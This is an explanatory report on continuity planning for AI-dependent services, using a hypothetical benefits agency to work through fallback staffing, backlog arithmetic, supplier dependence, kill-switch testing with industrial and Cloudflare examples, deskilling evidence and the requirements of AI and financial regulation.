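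Fixed rules suit claims that need little judgement. For instance, the agency could renew a benefit automatically if the claimant's income, rent and household had not changed. The rules should either approve a claim or pass it to a caseworker, but never refuse it, because a crude rule would turn away people whose circumstances it did not cover. Somebody must also update the rules whenever benefit rates change, even in years when nobody uses the rules.

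A second supplier's model needs the same testing as the first before it decides real claims. Even if it makes as few mistakes overall as the first, it may make them on different claims, so some people's results would depend on which model was running. The agency should record which supplier's model decided each claim, as it should for versions of its own.

Deferring decisions can give the agency time to put the other fallbacks in place. It is least harmful for renewals, provided the agency keeps paying the existing benefit while the claimant waits.

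### The agency's backlog

Suppose the agency relies mainly on manual work. Its 40 caseworkers can each decide 25 claims a day. Its 12 reviewers can help because they have no new model decisions to check while the model is off. Another eight trained people can come from other teams. These 60 staff decide 1,500 claims a day, and the backlog grows by the other 2,500. The agency limits the backlog to 10,000 undecided claims, which it thinks it could clear within four working days of restarting the model.

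days until the limit = limit / (claims arriving per day − claims decided per day)

With 60 staff, the agency reaches the limit after 10,000 / 2,500 = 4 days. With only 20 staff deciding 500 claims a day, the backlog would grow by 3,500 a day and pass the limit in under three days. The extra 40 people add only about one day because even 60 staff can decide fewer than half of the claims that arrive. The agency would need 80 staff to stay within the limit during a five-day stop, 120 for a ten-day stop, and 160 to carry on indefinitely.

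The plan may also count the twelve reviewers twice. If the model has been making errors, the agency needs them to find and correct past decisions. The remaining 48 staff decide 1,200 claims a day, so the agency reaches its limit after about three and a half days.

The order in which staff take claims matters as much as the size of the backlog. If they work in order of arrival, somebody who applies at the end of the fourth day joins a queue of 10,000, which 60 staff would need almost seven working days to clear. A claimant with no money for food might wait as long as one with savings. If staff take the 400 urgent claims first, even 20 staff could decide all of them on the day they arrive. The backlog stays the same size but contains only less urgent claims.

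Somebody has to identify the urgent claims. Sorting the 4,000 daily claims at one minute each would take staff about 67 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people. They could decide about 200 claims in that time. A question on the application form would take much less staff time, although some people would overstate their need and others would not realise they qualified.

Provisional payments would also help. Suppose the agency pays all 1,600 daily renewals without a full check, and the 60 staff concentrate on the 2,400 new claims. The number of people waiting for money then grows by only 900 a day and would take eleven days to reach 10,000. Staff must still check the renewals later, so the total backlog of undecided cases still grows by 2,500 a day. The agency should set separate limits for the number of people waiting for money and the number of unchecked payments.

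### Returning to normal

After a five-day stop with 60 staff, the agency has 12,500 undecided claims. Once the model is back, it can decide each day's new claims and 1,000 old ones, while the staff decide another 1,500 old ones. Together they clear the backlog in 12,500 / 2,500 = 5 working days, so the service returns to normal ten working days after the stop began.

Staff shortages make the backlog larger and slower to clear. A team of 20 would have 17,500 undecided claims after five days. It could itself decide only 500 old claims a day, so even with the model's help it would need nearly twelve more days to catch up.

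These calculations assume that the agency can trust the model as soon as it is running. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* recommends separate targets for restoring a service and for restoring confidence in its output. The agency could require the repaired model to pass a test on claims it previously got wrong, then give it 10% of new claims on the first day, 50% on the second and all of them on the third. With the 60 staff deciding 1,500 claims a day throughout, the backlog would keep growing for two days, to 15,100, and clearing it would take about eight days instead of five. The agency's limit on the backlog should leave room for this slower recovery, or managers will be tempted to skip the gradual restart when they are under most pressure.

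The agency also needs to set a condition for sending its borrowed staff back. If they leave as soon as the model restarts, nobody will be available to take over if the repair fails.

### Shelby's framework

ISO 22301 applies to any kind of disruption and does not single out AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) adapts continuity planning to AI in regulated firms, particularly British financial companies. Shelby argues that most AI rules concern whether a system is trustworthy, while resilience rules concern whether a service survives when something goes wrong. A bank could have an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still have no way to serve customers without it. Shelby thinks firms miss this because one team usually assesses models and another plans for disruption, and the two rarely share a register.

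The first step in the framework is to map every AI component to the services that rely on it. This is difficult because suppliers often build AI into other products, and staff may add it to a process without telling whoever keeps the register. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* reports that most impact analyses also leave out the model's version, its data and instructions, and the systems it can reach. The benefits agency might discover that its caseworkers can see payslips only through a scanning tool that uses AI from the same supplier as the agency's model. If that supplier failed, the agency would lose both the model and its manual fallback.

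Shelby then classes each component by its criticality, or how badly its failure would damage an important service, and by its substitutability. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt an alternative within acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, for example with staff or fixed rules. It is irreducible if the service has no workable alternative. Shelby combines these classes into four tiers. The examples below apply these tiers to the benefits agency.

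| Tier | Criticality and substitutability | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, irreducible | The claims model, if nobody else can decide claims | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High, degradable or substitutable | The claims model, if 60 trained staff can take over | Set limits for working without it and practise doing so |
| 3 | Low, irreducible | A tool that reads old handwritten files | Monitor it, and check that important services do not start to rely on it |
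| 4 | Low, substitutable | An assistant that drafts internal emails | Ordinary monitoring |

The same model can move between tiers without any change to its software. Shelby gives the example of a customer-service assistant at a firm that still has a staffed contact centre. The assistant is in Tier 2, but it moves towards Tier 1 if the firm cuts the contact centre because the assistant works well. In another example, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine learning model. The model is in Tier 1 if the firm has deleted the rules and has no other way to monitor payments.

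The framework is conceptual. Its three worked examples are stylised and Shelby reports no trial in a working firm, so there is no evidence yet that firms using it recover faster. Two assessors could also reasonably put the same component in different tiers, because "acceptable effort" is not quantified. Shelby accepts that the classes are qualitative and suggests a score based on the time and effort needed to replace a component. The agency could start by setting its own limits, counting a fallback for urgent claims as workable only if it can be deciding 400 claims a day within four hours of a stop.

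### A tolerance for wrong output

Limits on downtime do not help when a model keeps running but its decisions get worse. This silent degradation can happen because the pool of applicants has changed or because a supplier has altered the model without notice. The model still responds on time and in the right format, so a monitor that checks only availability reports no problem. Engineers use the term "grey failure" when a component is neither fully working nor fully broken, and Shelby argues that AI makes this the normal kind of failure.

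Microsoft's records only partly support that. In 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, the service returned an answer without reporting an error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Slow or failing services and failed deployments were much more common. But the records cannot include degradation that nobody noticed, so they probably understate how often it happens.

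The records also suggest that monitoring was poor. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Of the alarms that monitors raised about generative AI, 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference, and monitoring may well have improved since early 2024.

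Shelby proposes that firms set an impact tolerance for correctness as well as for outages, and decide in advance how bad the output must be before they treat the service as failed. This fits ISO 22301, which defines a disruption as an unplanned, negative deviation from the expected delivery of a service according to the organisation's objectives. If one of an agency's objectives is to pay the right people, a model that pays the wrong ones causes a disruption even if it never goes offline.

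Suppose the agency allows a single incident to cause at most 400 wrong decisions beyond the usual 80 a day. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the model reaches that limit in five days. If the rate rises to 20%, the model makes 720 extra errors a day and reaches the limit in just over half a day. A tolerance set in errors therefore allows less time for a more severe fault, while a tolerance set in days would allow the same time for both.

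The agency must then check whether it could detect a fault in time. If the alarm is set at ten errors in a daily sample of 200, a doubled error rate has a 19% chance of going unnoticed for five days. The agency would therefore exceed its tolerance in about one such incident in five, even if managers stopped the model as soon as the alarm sounded. Checking 400 decisions a day, with the alarm at 16 errors, would cut this chance to about 2%. For the larger fault, the reviewers need to count errors as they go. At an error rate of 20%, they would find the tenth error after about 50 checks, a quarter of the way through the day, by which time the model would have made about 180 extra errors, compared with 720 if they reported only at the end of the day.

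Shelby also suggests checking a model against "canary sets", or cases with known answers. The agency could send the same 100 test claims to the model every morning. If the supplier made a change that altered 3% of decisions, at least one test result would change with 95% probability (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The test would not detect a change in who applies, so the agency would still need its daily sample of real decisions. It would also produce false alarms if the model sometimes gave different answers to identical claims, as many language models do.

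Silent degradation can also introduce errors into the fallback. Risk and Resilience Hub points out that manual procedures usually assume the system's earlier output was correct. If the model has been recording wages wrongly for two weeks before anyone notices, caseworkers who take over may rely on those figures, and provisional renewals may continue payments at the wrong rate. The plan should tell staff to go back to the original payslips for any claim the model handled after the fault began, or after the last date reviewers were confident it was working.

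### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby argues most firmly that a fallback a firm has documented but not resourced "is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts it as protection only if the firm has enough staff, and those staff can still do the work without the AI and practise often enough to keep that ability. If a firm has closed down the old manual process or let it decline, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and places the model in Tier 1, regardless of how it is listed in the register.

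An agency can gradually lose the staff and skills its fallback plan depends on. Suppose 15% of the agency's 60 trained staff leave each year and nobody trains replacements. About 27 would remain after five years and about 19 after seven. By then the agency could make fewer than 500 decisions a day, not the 1,500 in its plan. Skills can fade even if everyone stays. If all 60 staff were out of practice and could each decide only 15 claims a day, the backlog would reach its limit after just over three days instead of four.

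American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* raises the same doubt about banks. Their continuity plans describe manual reviews and alternative queues, but the banks have cut back their manual and rule-based processes as they have come to rely on AI to filter and prioritise work. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure how many plans would fail.

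An unstaffed plan still has some value, because a written procedure, a list of former caseworkers and an agreement to borrow staff could all shorten the time the agency needs to rebuild its manual service. They would probably not help within the one working day that urgent claimants can wait, so the agency should record how many claims it can decide manually today and treat any extra capacity as something it might obtain later.

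### Dependence on one supplier

A single AI company may supply several of an organisation's systems. In Shelby's third example, one company's model supports a firm's customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the checking of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but the firm would lose all of them together if the model became unavailable, so Shelby recommends assessing the supplier as a risk in its own right.

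Outages seem to have become more frequent. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports on Ookla's analysis of complaints from American users. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted days on which an AI service received more than ten times its own median number of complaints. Across four major AI apps, the number of such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and 39 of the 51 involved Anthropic's Claude. More people were using these services by 2026, so the same fault could produce more complaints, and the figures do not measure hours of downtime. Planners can also make their own estimates using the public data on OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI that Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) released with *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*.

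A supplier may also withdraw a working model, as Anthropic did under a government order in June 2026. Anthropic's older models were still available, but an order covering the whole company would have left its customers with no fallback unless they had another supplier. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes bills in the US Congress that could require developers to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, and advises the developers' customers to plan for such interruptions.

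A second supplier helps most if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the agency needs a model for 2,000 hours a year and each supplier is unavailable for 10 of them. If the failures are independent, both will be down at once for about three minutes a year (2,000 × 0.005²). But if both rent computers from the same cloud company, and its failures cause one of each supplier's ten hours of downtime, they will be down together for just over an hour, about 20 times as long. Notebookcheck (2026) makes the same point about paying for two AI subscriptions, which protect a user only if they "stand on different legs". It describes a small model on one's own hardware as more dependable, though less capable. The agency could keep such a model for simple renewals.

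Switching suppliers in an emergency requires work beforehand. Shelby recommends putting a software layer between the firm's programs and the model, so that engineers can replace the supplier without rewriting everything, and avoiding features that only one supplier offers. The agency's exit plan should also include its own copy of the claims data, the instructions it gives the model, and a set of past claims with correct answers for testing a replacement. On 1,000 test claims, a replacement with a true error rate of 2% would usually show a rate between about 1% and 3%. That is precise enough to rule out a very bad model, but the agency would still need to start the replacement on a small share of real claims.

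An organisation's exit plan may not work if others rely on the same backup supplier. Suppose ten agencies use one supplier and have all chosen the same second supplier, which has spare capacity for 20,000 claims a day. If the first supplier fails, the agencies send the second one 40,000 claims a day, and half get no decision. Each agency's plan would have passed if tested alone. An agency can reserve capacity by contract, but it usually cannot see what the others have arranged. Shelby concludes that only authorities with a view of the whole sector can assess this risk, and Britain's financial regulators have begun to look at it.

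Shared models can also cause many firms to make the same mistake. If ten lenders use the same model, all ten may wrongly reject an applicant whom a lender with a different model might have accepted. The lenders won't notice anything unusual when they compare their decisions with their competitors'.

### Do spare staff cancel the savings?

Managers may object that keeping people to replace the model defeats the purpose of automation, which is to save labour. The objection is partly right. Deciding all 4,000 claims by hand would take 160 staff, who would cost £6.4 million a year at £40,000 each. Keeping 60 people idle in case the model failed would cost £2.4 million a year, more than a third of the saving before counting the price of the model.

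In the earlier example, a ready fallback cut the cost of a day's suspension from £40,000 to £10,000. If that £30,000 daily saving were its only benefit, the agency would have to suspend the model for 80 days a year to justify 60 idle staff.

But the staff can spend most of their time on appeals, complicated cases and reviews, and decide ordinary claims by hand one day a month to keep in practice. For 60 people, this takes 720 working days a year, or about three full-time staff, and costs about £115,000. The practice would pay for itself if the system were suspended for four days a year. The true cost is lower, because the claims decided on practice days are real work. During a five-day stop, manual work by all 60 people would take 300 working days away from their other duties, and appeals would take longer.

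The fallback also makes managers more willing to stop a faulty model. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable. The paper concerns catastrophes in which an AI system escapes human control, and it does not test the claim experimentally, but the reasoning also applies to a benefits office. For the agency, making suspension cheaper lowered the threshold for stopping the model from a 10% probability of a fault to 2.5%. If a fault does £400,000 of harm a day, stopping it one day earlier would pay for more than three years of practice.

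Less important systems need less preparation. If the assistant that drafts internal emails fails, staff can write their own, so the agency doesn't need to train anyone to replace it. The agency can also keep fewer trained caseworkers if fixed rules handle simple renewals, provided somebody maintains the rules. With rules deciding 1,200 claims a day, 60 staff would reach the backlog limit in nearly eight days instead of four, and 32 staff would reach it in five.

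## How can an organisation know that its stop and its fallback will work?

The benefits agency may have a switch to suspend its model and a list of 60 people who can decide claims by hand, but it may never have used either. It can't tell whether the switch works just by looking at it. Chemical plants have the same problem with their emergency valves, so their engineers use proof testing, which means operating a safety device at set intervals to find out whether it still works.

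### Proof tests in industry

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure may shut the plant down unnecessarily, which staff notice at once, while a dangerous failure may stop a safety device from working when they need it. A dangerous failure that the device's own diagnostics miss stays hidden until a test or an emergency, and the chance that one has occurred grows with the time since the last test.

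Let r be the rate of these hidden failures and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is close to zero. Just before the next one, it is about rT. An emergency could come at any point in between, so on average

chance of failure when needed ≈ rT / 2

If r is 0.1 a year, or about one failure in ten years, the average chance that the device has failed is 5% with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly tests. If nobody tests it for five years, the chance that it has failed by the end is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. This case needs the exponential because the simpler formula is accurate only when rT is small.

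The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and that emergencies are much rarer than tests. If the agency expected to need its switch every two years and tested it every two years, it would often discover during an emergency that the switch was broken.

A further assumption is that each test finds every fault. In practice, staff may be unable to test a part without destroying it, interrupting the process or exposing workers to danger. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the example of a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and can be fully tested only when the plant shuts down every four years. With only that full test, the valve has an average 3.2% chance of failing when needed. Adding a partial test every three months would find faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year, and would cut the average to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests would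 not bring it below 1.4%, because the remaining faults could go unnoticed for up to four years.

A device can also pass its tests and then fail. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England and caused a huge explosion. *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes a gauge on the tank for staff to watch and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. The gauge stuck. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but the supplier had not explained this and nobody had fitted one, according to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, adds that the depot had recently installed this new type of switch without assessing the change. The switch had appeared to work in maintenance tests, although operating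 staff said otherwise.

### Why software also needs tests after changes

A switch that once stopped the agency's model may no longer work, because something else has usually changed since then. Engineers update the letter program, the security team tightens permissions, or the only manager with the right access retires.

The number of changes therefore matters more than the number of months. If each change has a probability q of breaking the switch, the chance that at least one of n changes has broken it is

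1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each change had a 1 in 500 chance of breaking the switch, 100 changes would give an 18% chance of a broken switch, and 10 changes a 2% chance. The agency should test the switch after any change to the programs around it, and at regular intervals, because a supplier may change something without telling anyone.

A change of model can weaken the controls even if the switch still works. Carlucci and colleagues note that a new model may change the system's behaviour overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. They also describe a slower drift, in which staff grant exceptions, delete alarms that have never found anything and leave the review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but all of them weaken control. The paper infers these patterns from public documents and does not measure how common they are. Still, they are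 a good reason to start some tests with the alarm that should lead someone to use the switch. The known errors that the agency uses to test its reviewers could also show whether the alarm sounds and anyone responds.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, caused an outage by using an off-switch that had helped it several times before. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They began raising the amount of each web request that their filter could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and customers did not depend on it, so the engineers followed the standard procedure and turned it off with their "killswitch".

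The killswitch disables individual filtering rules. Typical rules block, log or skip a request, but the testing tool used a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Nobody had applied the killswitch to an "execute" rule before. The software correctly skipped the test rules, but a later step produced an error when it tried to read their missing results.

The change reached the whole network within about a minute. Websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of rules then returned an error to almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident after three minutes, and staff restored all traffic 25 minutes after the change.

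The bug had been in the code for many years, so repeating a test on an ordinary rule would not have found it. Engineers needed to test different kinds of rule. Cloudflare names four actions and was running two versions of its software, which makes eight combinations. Trying the killswitch once on each, with the standard rules in place, would probably have exposed the bug. At the agency, a switch that works for single people might crash the letter program on joint claims, because that program expects a result for each partner. The agency should test the switch on every type of claim.

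The outage also spread widely because the killswitch relied on a system that sends changes everywhere at once. Turning off an unneeded testing tool did not require that speed, although an emergency stop might. Engineers could give a switch two settings, one that acts everywhere immediately and one that starts with a few servers. Cloudflare had begun work on more gradual releases after a longer outage on 18 November, but had not finished. On 19 December Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would prioritise this work over everything else, under a plan named "Code Orange: Fail Small".

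Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports killswitches, because engineers will always need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. The same switch had limited earlier incidents at Cloudflare, which is consistent with this view.

### Do people lose the skills a fallback needs?

The staff who take over from a model may also have lost some of their skill while it was in use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find these growths in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one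 adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and compared two periods, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences. The fall was larger at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

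The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. If the software helps, one would expect a rate above the original 28.4%, but this was lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether the software was on or off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as hypothesis-generating.

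Later research has not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors' rate after removal runs from about 23% to about 31%, so the study can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

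Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in performance in colonoscopies without AI over three years at a Japanese centre, even though AI was used in half of its examination rooms throughout. The doctors might have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

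None of these studies resembles the agency's hardest case, because all the doctors kept doing colonoscopies. A caseworker who has not decided a claim for five years may have lost much more skill, and the rules will probably have changed too. The agency therefore needs to measure its own staff's skills. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend practising regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. They argue that clinicians can reasonably practise one task less and give others more attention, as long as their organisation preserves the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong.

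The agency's monthly practice day could provide this measure. Its 60 trained staff decide 1,500 claims without seeing the model's answers, while the model decides copies of the same claims. If staff get 3% wrong, the model gets 2% wrong and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 73 claims. The 12 reviewers could check those claims in little more than an hour and find nearly all the staff's errors. If the staff's true error rate is 3%, the reviewers would usually find between 32 and 58 staff errors. A higher number would suggest that skills had slipped or that the written procedure was out of date.

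### A ladder of tests

The agency can start with tests that don't affect any running system and work up to switching off the whole model. Each test is more realistic than the last but usually costs more, so it makes sense to fix the faults found in one before trying the next.

| Test | What the agency does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Staff read the plan and check the names, permissions and supplier contracts | Missing authority, departed staff, steps that contradict each other | Whether anyone can carry out the plan |
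| Table-top exercise | Managers talk through an invented fault, with new information every few minutes | How long they take to decide, and whether they agree on who decides | Whether the switch works |
| Component test | Engineers operate the switch on a test copy of the system, with every type of claim | Whether the switch responds, and some faults in the programs around it | Faults that arise only with real data, connections or volumes |
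| Fallback in parallel | Caseworkers decide copies of real claims while the model keeps running | Their speed and error rate | Whether claims and files reach them when the model stops |
| Partial live switch-off | The duty manager suspends housing claims for a morning | Whether the handover works with real claims | Problems that appear only at full volume or in other types of claim |
| Full switch-off | The duty manager suspends the whole model and later restarts it | Whether the stop, fallback and restart work together | Whether they would work during a longer stop or another failure |

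A document check can reveal gaps in authority. Carlucci and colleagues did something similar with the published safety frameworks of AI developers. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's use, but none with authority to reduce it or pause the model. The companies may have assigned these powers internally, but an outsider could not tell from the documents. The agency's own staff could settle such a question with a phone call.

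Table-top exercises are most useful when they include inconvenient details. If a full suspension needs two managers, the exercise could take place with one of them on leave. It could also include ambiguous evidence, such as an alarm with a 3.6% chance of signalling a real fault, to test whether the managers apply the threshold they agreed on.

The fourth step tests the fallback but not the stop, so the agency could pass it and still have no working switch. A component test does not assess the caseworkers. Shelby recommends treating an unworkable fallback as a very serious finding.

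Some faults appear only at scale. When Google restarted its quota-checking program in June 2025, the overload occurred in larger regions, so a trial in a small region would probably have missed it. Other faults appear only when something else has broken. Staff may need the agency's ordinary login system to reach the switch, and the same incident may have disabled both. After its December outage, Cloudflare said it would improve its "break glass" procedures, which let staff carry out critical operations during other failures. The agency could repeat a component test with the usual login system unavailable.

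Staff also perform differently when they know a test is coming. The agency might announce its first full switch-off weeks ahead to limit the risk, then announce only the month for later ones. A surprise table-top exercise is much safer than a surprise switch-off and still shows whether staff can find the plan.

### What to measure

The agency should set a target for each part of the test beforehand, because a report that "the switch worked" can leave out a lot. In the invented example below, the duty manager suspends the model at eleven on a Wednesday, when 400 letters are waiting to go out. The model stays off for two hours after it should have reached a safe state, and 1,000 claims arrive in that time.

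| Measure | Definition | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to safe state | From the order until new claims are waiting safely and existing benefits are secure | 30 minutes | 22 minutes, apart from one backup server |
| Share of activity stopped | Share of new claims that the model no longer decides | 100% | 98% |
| Work in progress accounted for | Unsent letters that staff can find and hold | All 400 | 391 |
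| Backlog | Undecided claims after two hours | 625 | 680 |
| Fallback error rate | Share of caseworkers' decisions that are wrong | 3% | 4%, or 12 of 300 |
| Time to restart | From restarting the model until the backlog is gone | 2 hours | About 2.5 hours |

The two smallest shortfalls are the most worrying. The missing 2% came from the backup server, which kept deciding ten claims an hour. During a five-day suspension, it would decide 400 claims. If a fault made 20% of those decisions wrong, it would produce 80 errors while everyone believed the model was off. The nine missing letters may have gone out already, or they may never go out. Engineers should fix both problems and repeat the test.

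The backlog was larger than planned because caseworkers decided 300 claims, a fifth fewer than the 375 in the plan. The slower pace also delayed the return to normal. The error rate is less informative, because 12 errors in 300 claims could easily be chance. At a true rate of 3%, staff would make nine on average. The monthly practice days provide a much larger sample.

The agency should also record the delay between an alarm and the order to stop, which these six measures do not include. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking this delay over time, along with the number and age of exceptions to the safety rules. A steady rise in any of these could reveal a problem before the next test.

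A single successful test is weak evidence because the switch may work only some of the time, such as when traffic is light. After four successes in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still 53%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. Switching off a live model that many times is impractical, so an agency should run most of its tests on a copy and vary the load, the type of claim and the time of day.

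### Can the test cause the outage?

A live test can bring down the service it is meant to protect, so managers may object to it. Cloudflare's engineers broke customers' websites by using an off-switch according to their procedure, and Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million after a disaster recovery test in 2011. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) notes that fully testing an industrial safety system can mean cutting the power or stopping the flow, which operators sometimes find unacceptable.

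Whether a test is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much harm a failed stop would do. Let c be the cost of one test, including the risk that it goes wrong, D the number of emergency stops the agency needs each year, and L the loss if one fails. The total yearly cost is about

c / T + D × L × rT / 2

The first part falls as tests become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when

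T = √(2c / (D × L × r))

Suppose a full test costs the agency £10,000 in staff time and delays, and has a 2% chance of causing a five-day outage at £40,000 a day. The outage risk adds £4,000, so c is £14,000. The agency needs an emergency stop once every two years. If the switch fails, the fault continues for five more days and does £400,000 of harm a day, so L is £2 million. With r at 0.1 a year, the best interval between tests is a little over six months.

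| Time between full tests | Yearly cost of tests | Expected yearly loss from failed stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £168,000 | £4,000 | £172,000 |
| 6 months | £28,000 | £25,000 | £53,000 |
| 1 year | £14,000 | £50,000 | £64,000 |
| 5 years | £3,000 | £213,000 | £216,000 |

The five-year row uses the exact average chance of failure, 21%, because the simpler formula would overstate it. On these figures, the objection is a strong argument against monthly full tests but a weak one against yearly tests. The objection is stronger when a failed stop does less harm. If the fault did only £40,000 of harm a day, yearly tests would cost more than five-yearly ones once the chance that a test causes an outage rose above about 5%.

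The agency can also make each test safer. It can begin with one type of claim, choose a time when the engineers who know the system are at work, and decide urgent claims by hand beforehand. It should agree on a condition for abandoning the test, such as any missing payment, and first rehearse the restart on a copy of the system. Testing on a quiet day is less demanding than testing on a busy one, but a fault that appears when the right people are present will usually do less damage than the same fault in an emergency.

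Some organisations cannot accept a full live test, for instance because lives depend on the system minute by minute. They can still run partial tests, but should treat whatever they leave untested as a continuing risk. Others can test during interruptions that would happen anyway, as HSE's example plant does with its valve during the four-yearly shutdown. If the agency takes its model offline each April to update benefit rates, it could use the real stop procedure to do so, have caseworkers decide that morning's claims, and measure the results at little extra cost.

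## What do laws and standards require?

The main laws and standards written for AI cover record-keeping more fully than stopping a system, and none expressly requires an organisation to test whether it can stop its system. Financial rules that apply to any technology require much more testing, but mostly of whether a service can keep running rather than whether someone can halt a faulty model.

The rules that apply to the benefits agency depend on where it is. In the European Union, its model would count as high-risk under the AI Act because it decides who is eligible for public assistance. An American federal agency would follow memorandum M-25-21, and a Canadian department would follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Anyone may adopt the two voluntary documents, which are the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards institute NIST and the management standard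 ISO/IEC 42001. The last three rows of the table apply only to financial firms.

| Instrument | Must records be kept? | Must a stop exist? | Who may use it? | Must it be tested? | Must there be a fallback? | When may operation resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, automatic logs | Yes | Staff whom the user organisation assigns to oversight | Not expressly | No, but backup plans can help show robustness | Not stated |
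| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, about the system and its risks | A fail-safe, where practicable | The agency decides | The system, but not expressly the fail-safe | No general duty | When the system meets the minimum practices |
| NIST MANAGE 2.4 (voluntary) | Recommended elsewhere in the framework | Recommended | People to whom the organisation gives the responsibility | Not expressly | Suggested in NIST's playbook | Playbook suggests setting criteria |
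| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | No, only guidance on rollback and turning off features | The organisation decides | No | Guidance only | Not stated |
| Canada's directive | Yes, including decisions | No, but a person makes the final decision in higher-impact cases | Not stated | The system, but not a stop | Yes, for higher-impact systems | Not stated |
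| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Yes, including during disruptions | Firms must be able to cut network connections instantly | The firm decides | Continuity plans at least yearly | Yes | After checks on the data |
| UK operational resilience rules | Yes, of services, tests and weaknesses | No | Not applicable | Regular tests of severe disruptions | In effect, for important services | Before disruption exceeds the impact tolerance |
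| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | Yes, a "kill functionality" | Designated staff, whom compliance staff must be able to reach | Continuity arrangements yearly | Plans for open orders and positions | After one kind of automatic stop, when a designated person allows it |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists record-keeping and human oversight among the seven groups of requirements that providers must build into high-risk systems.

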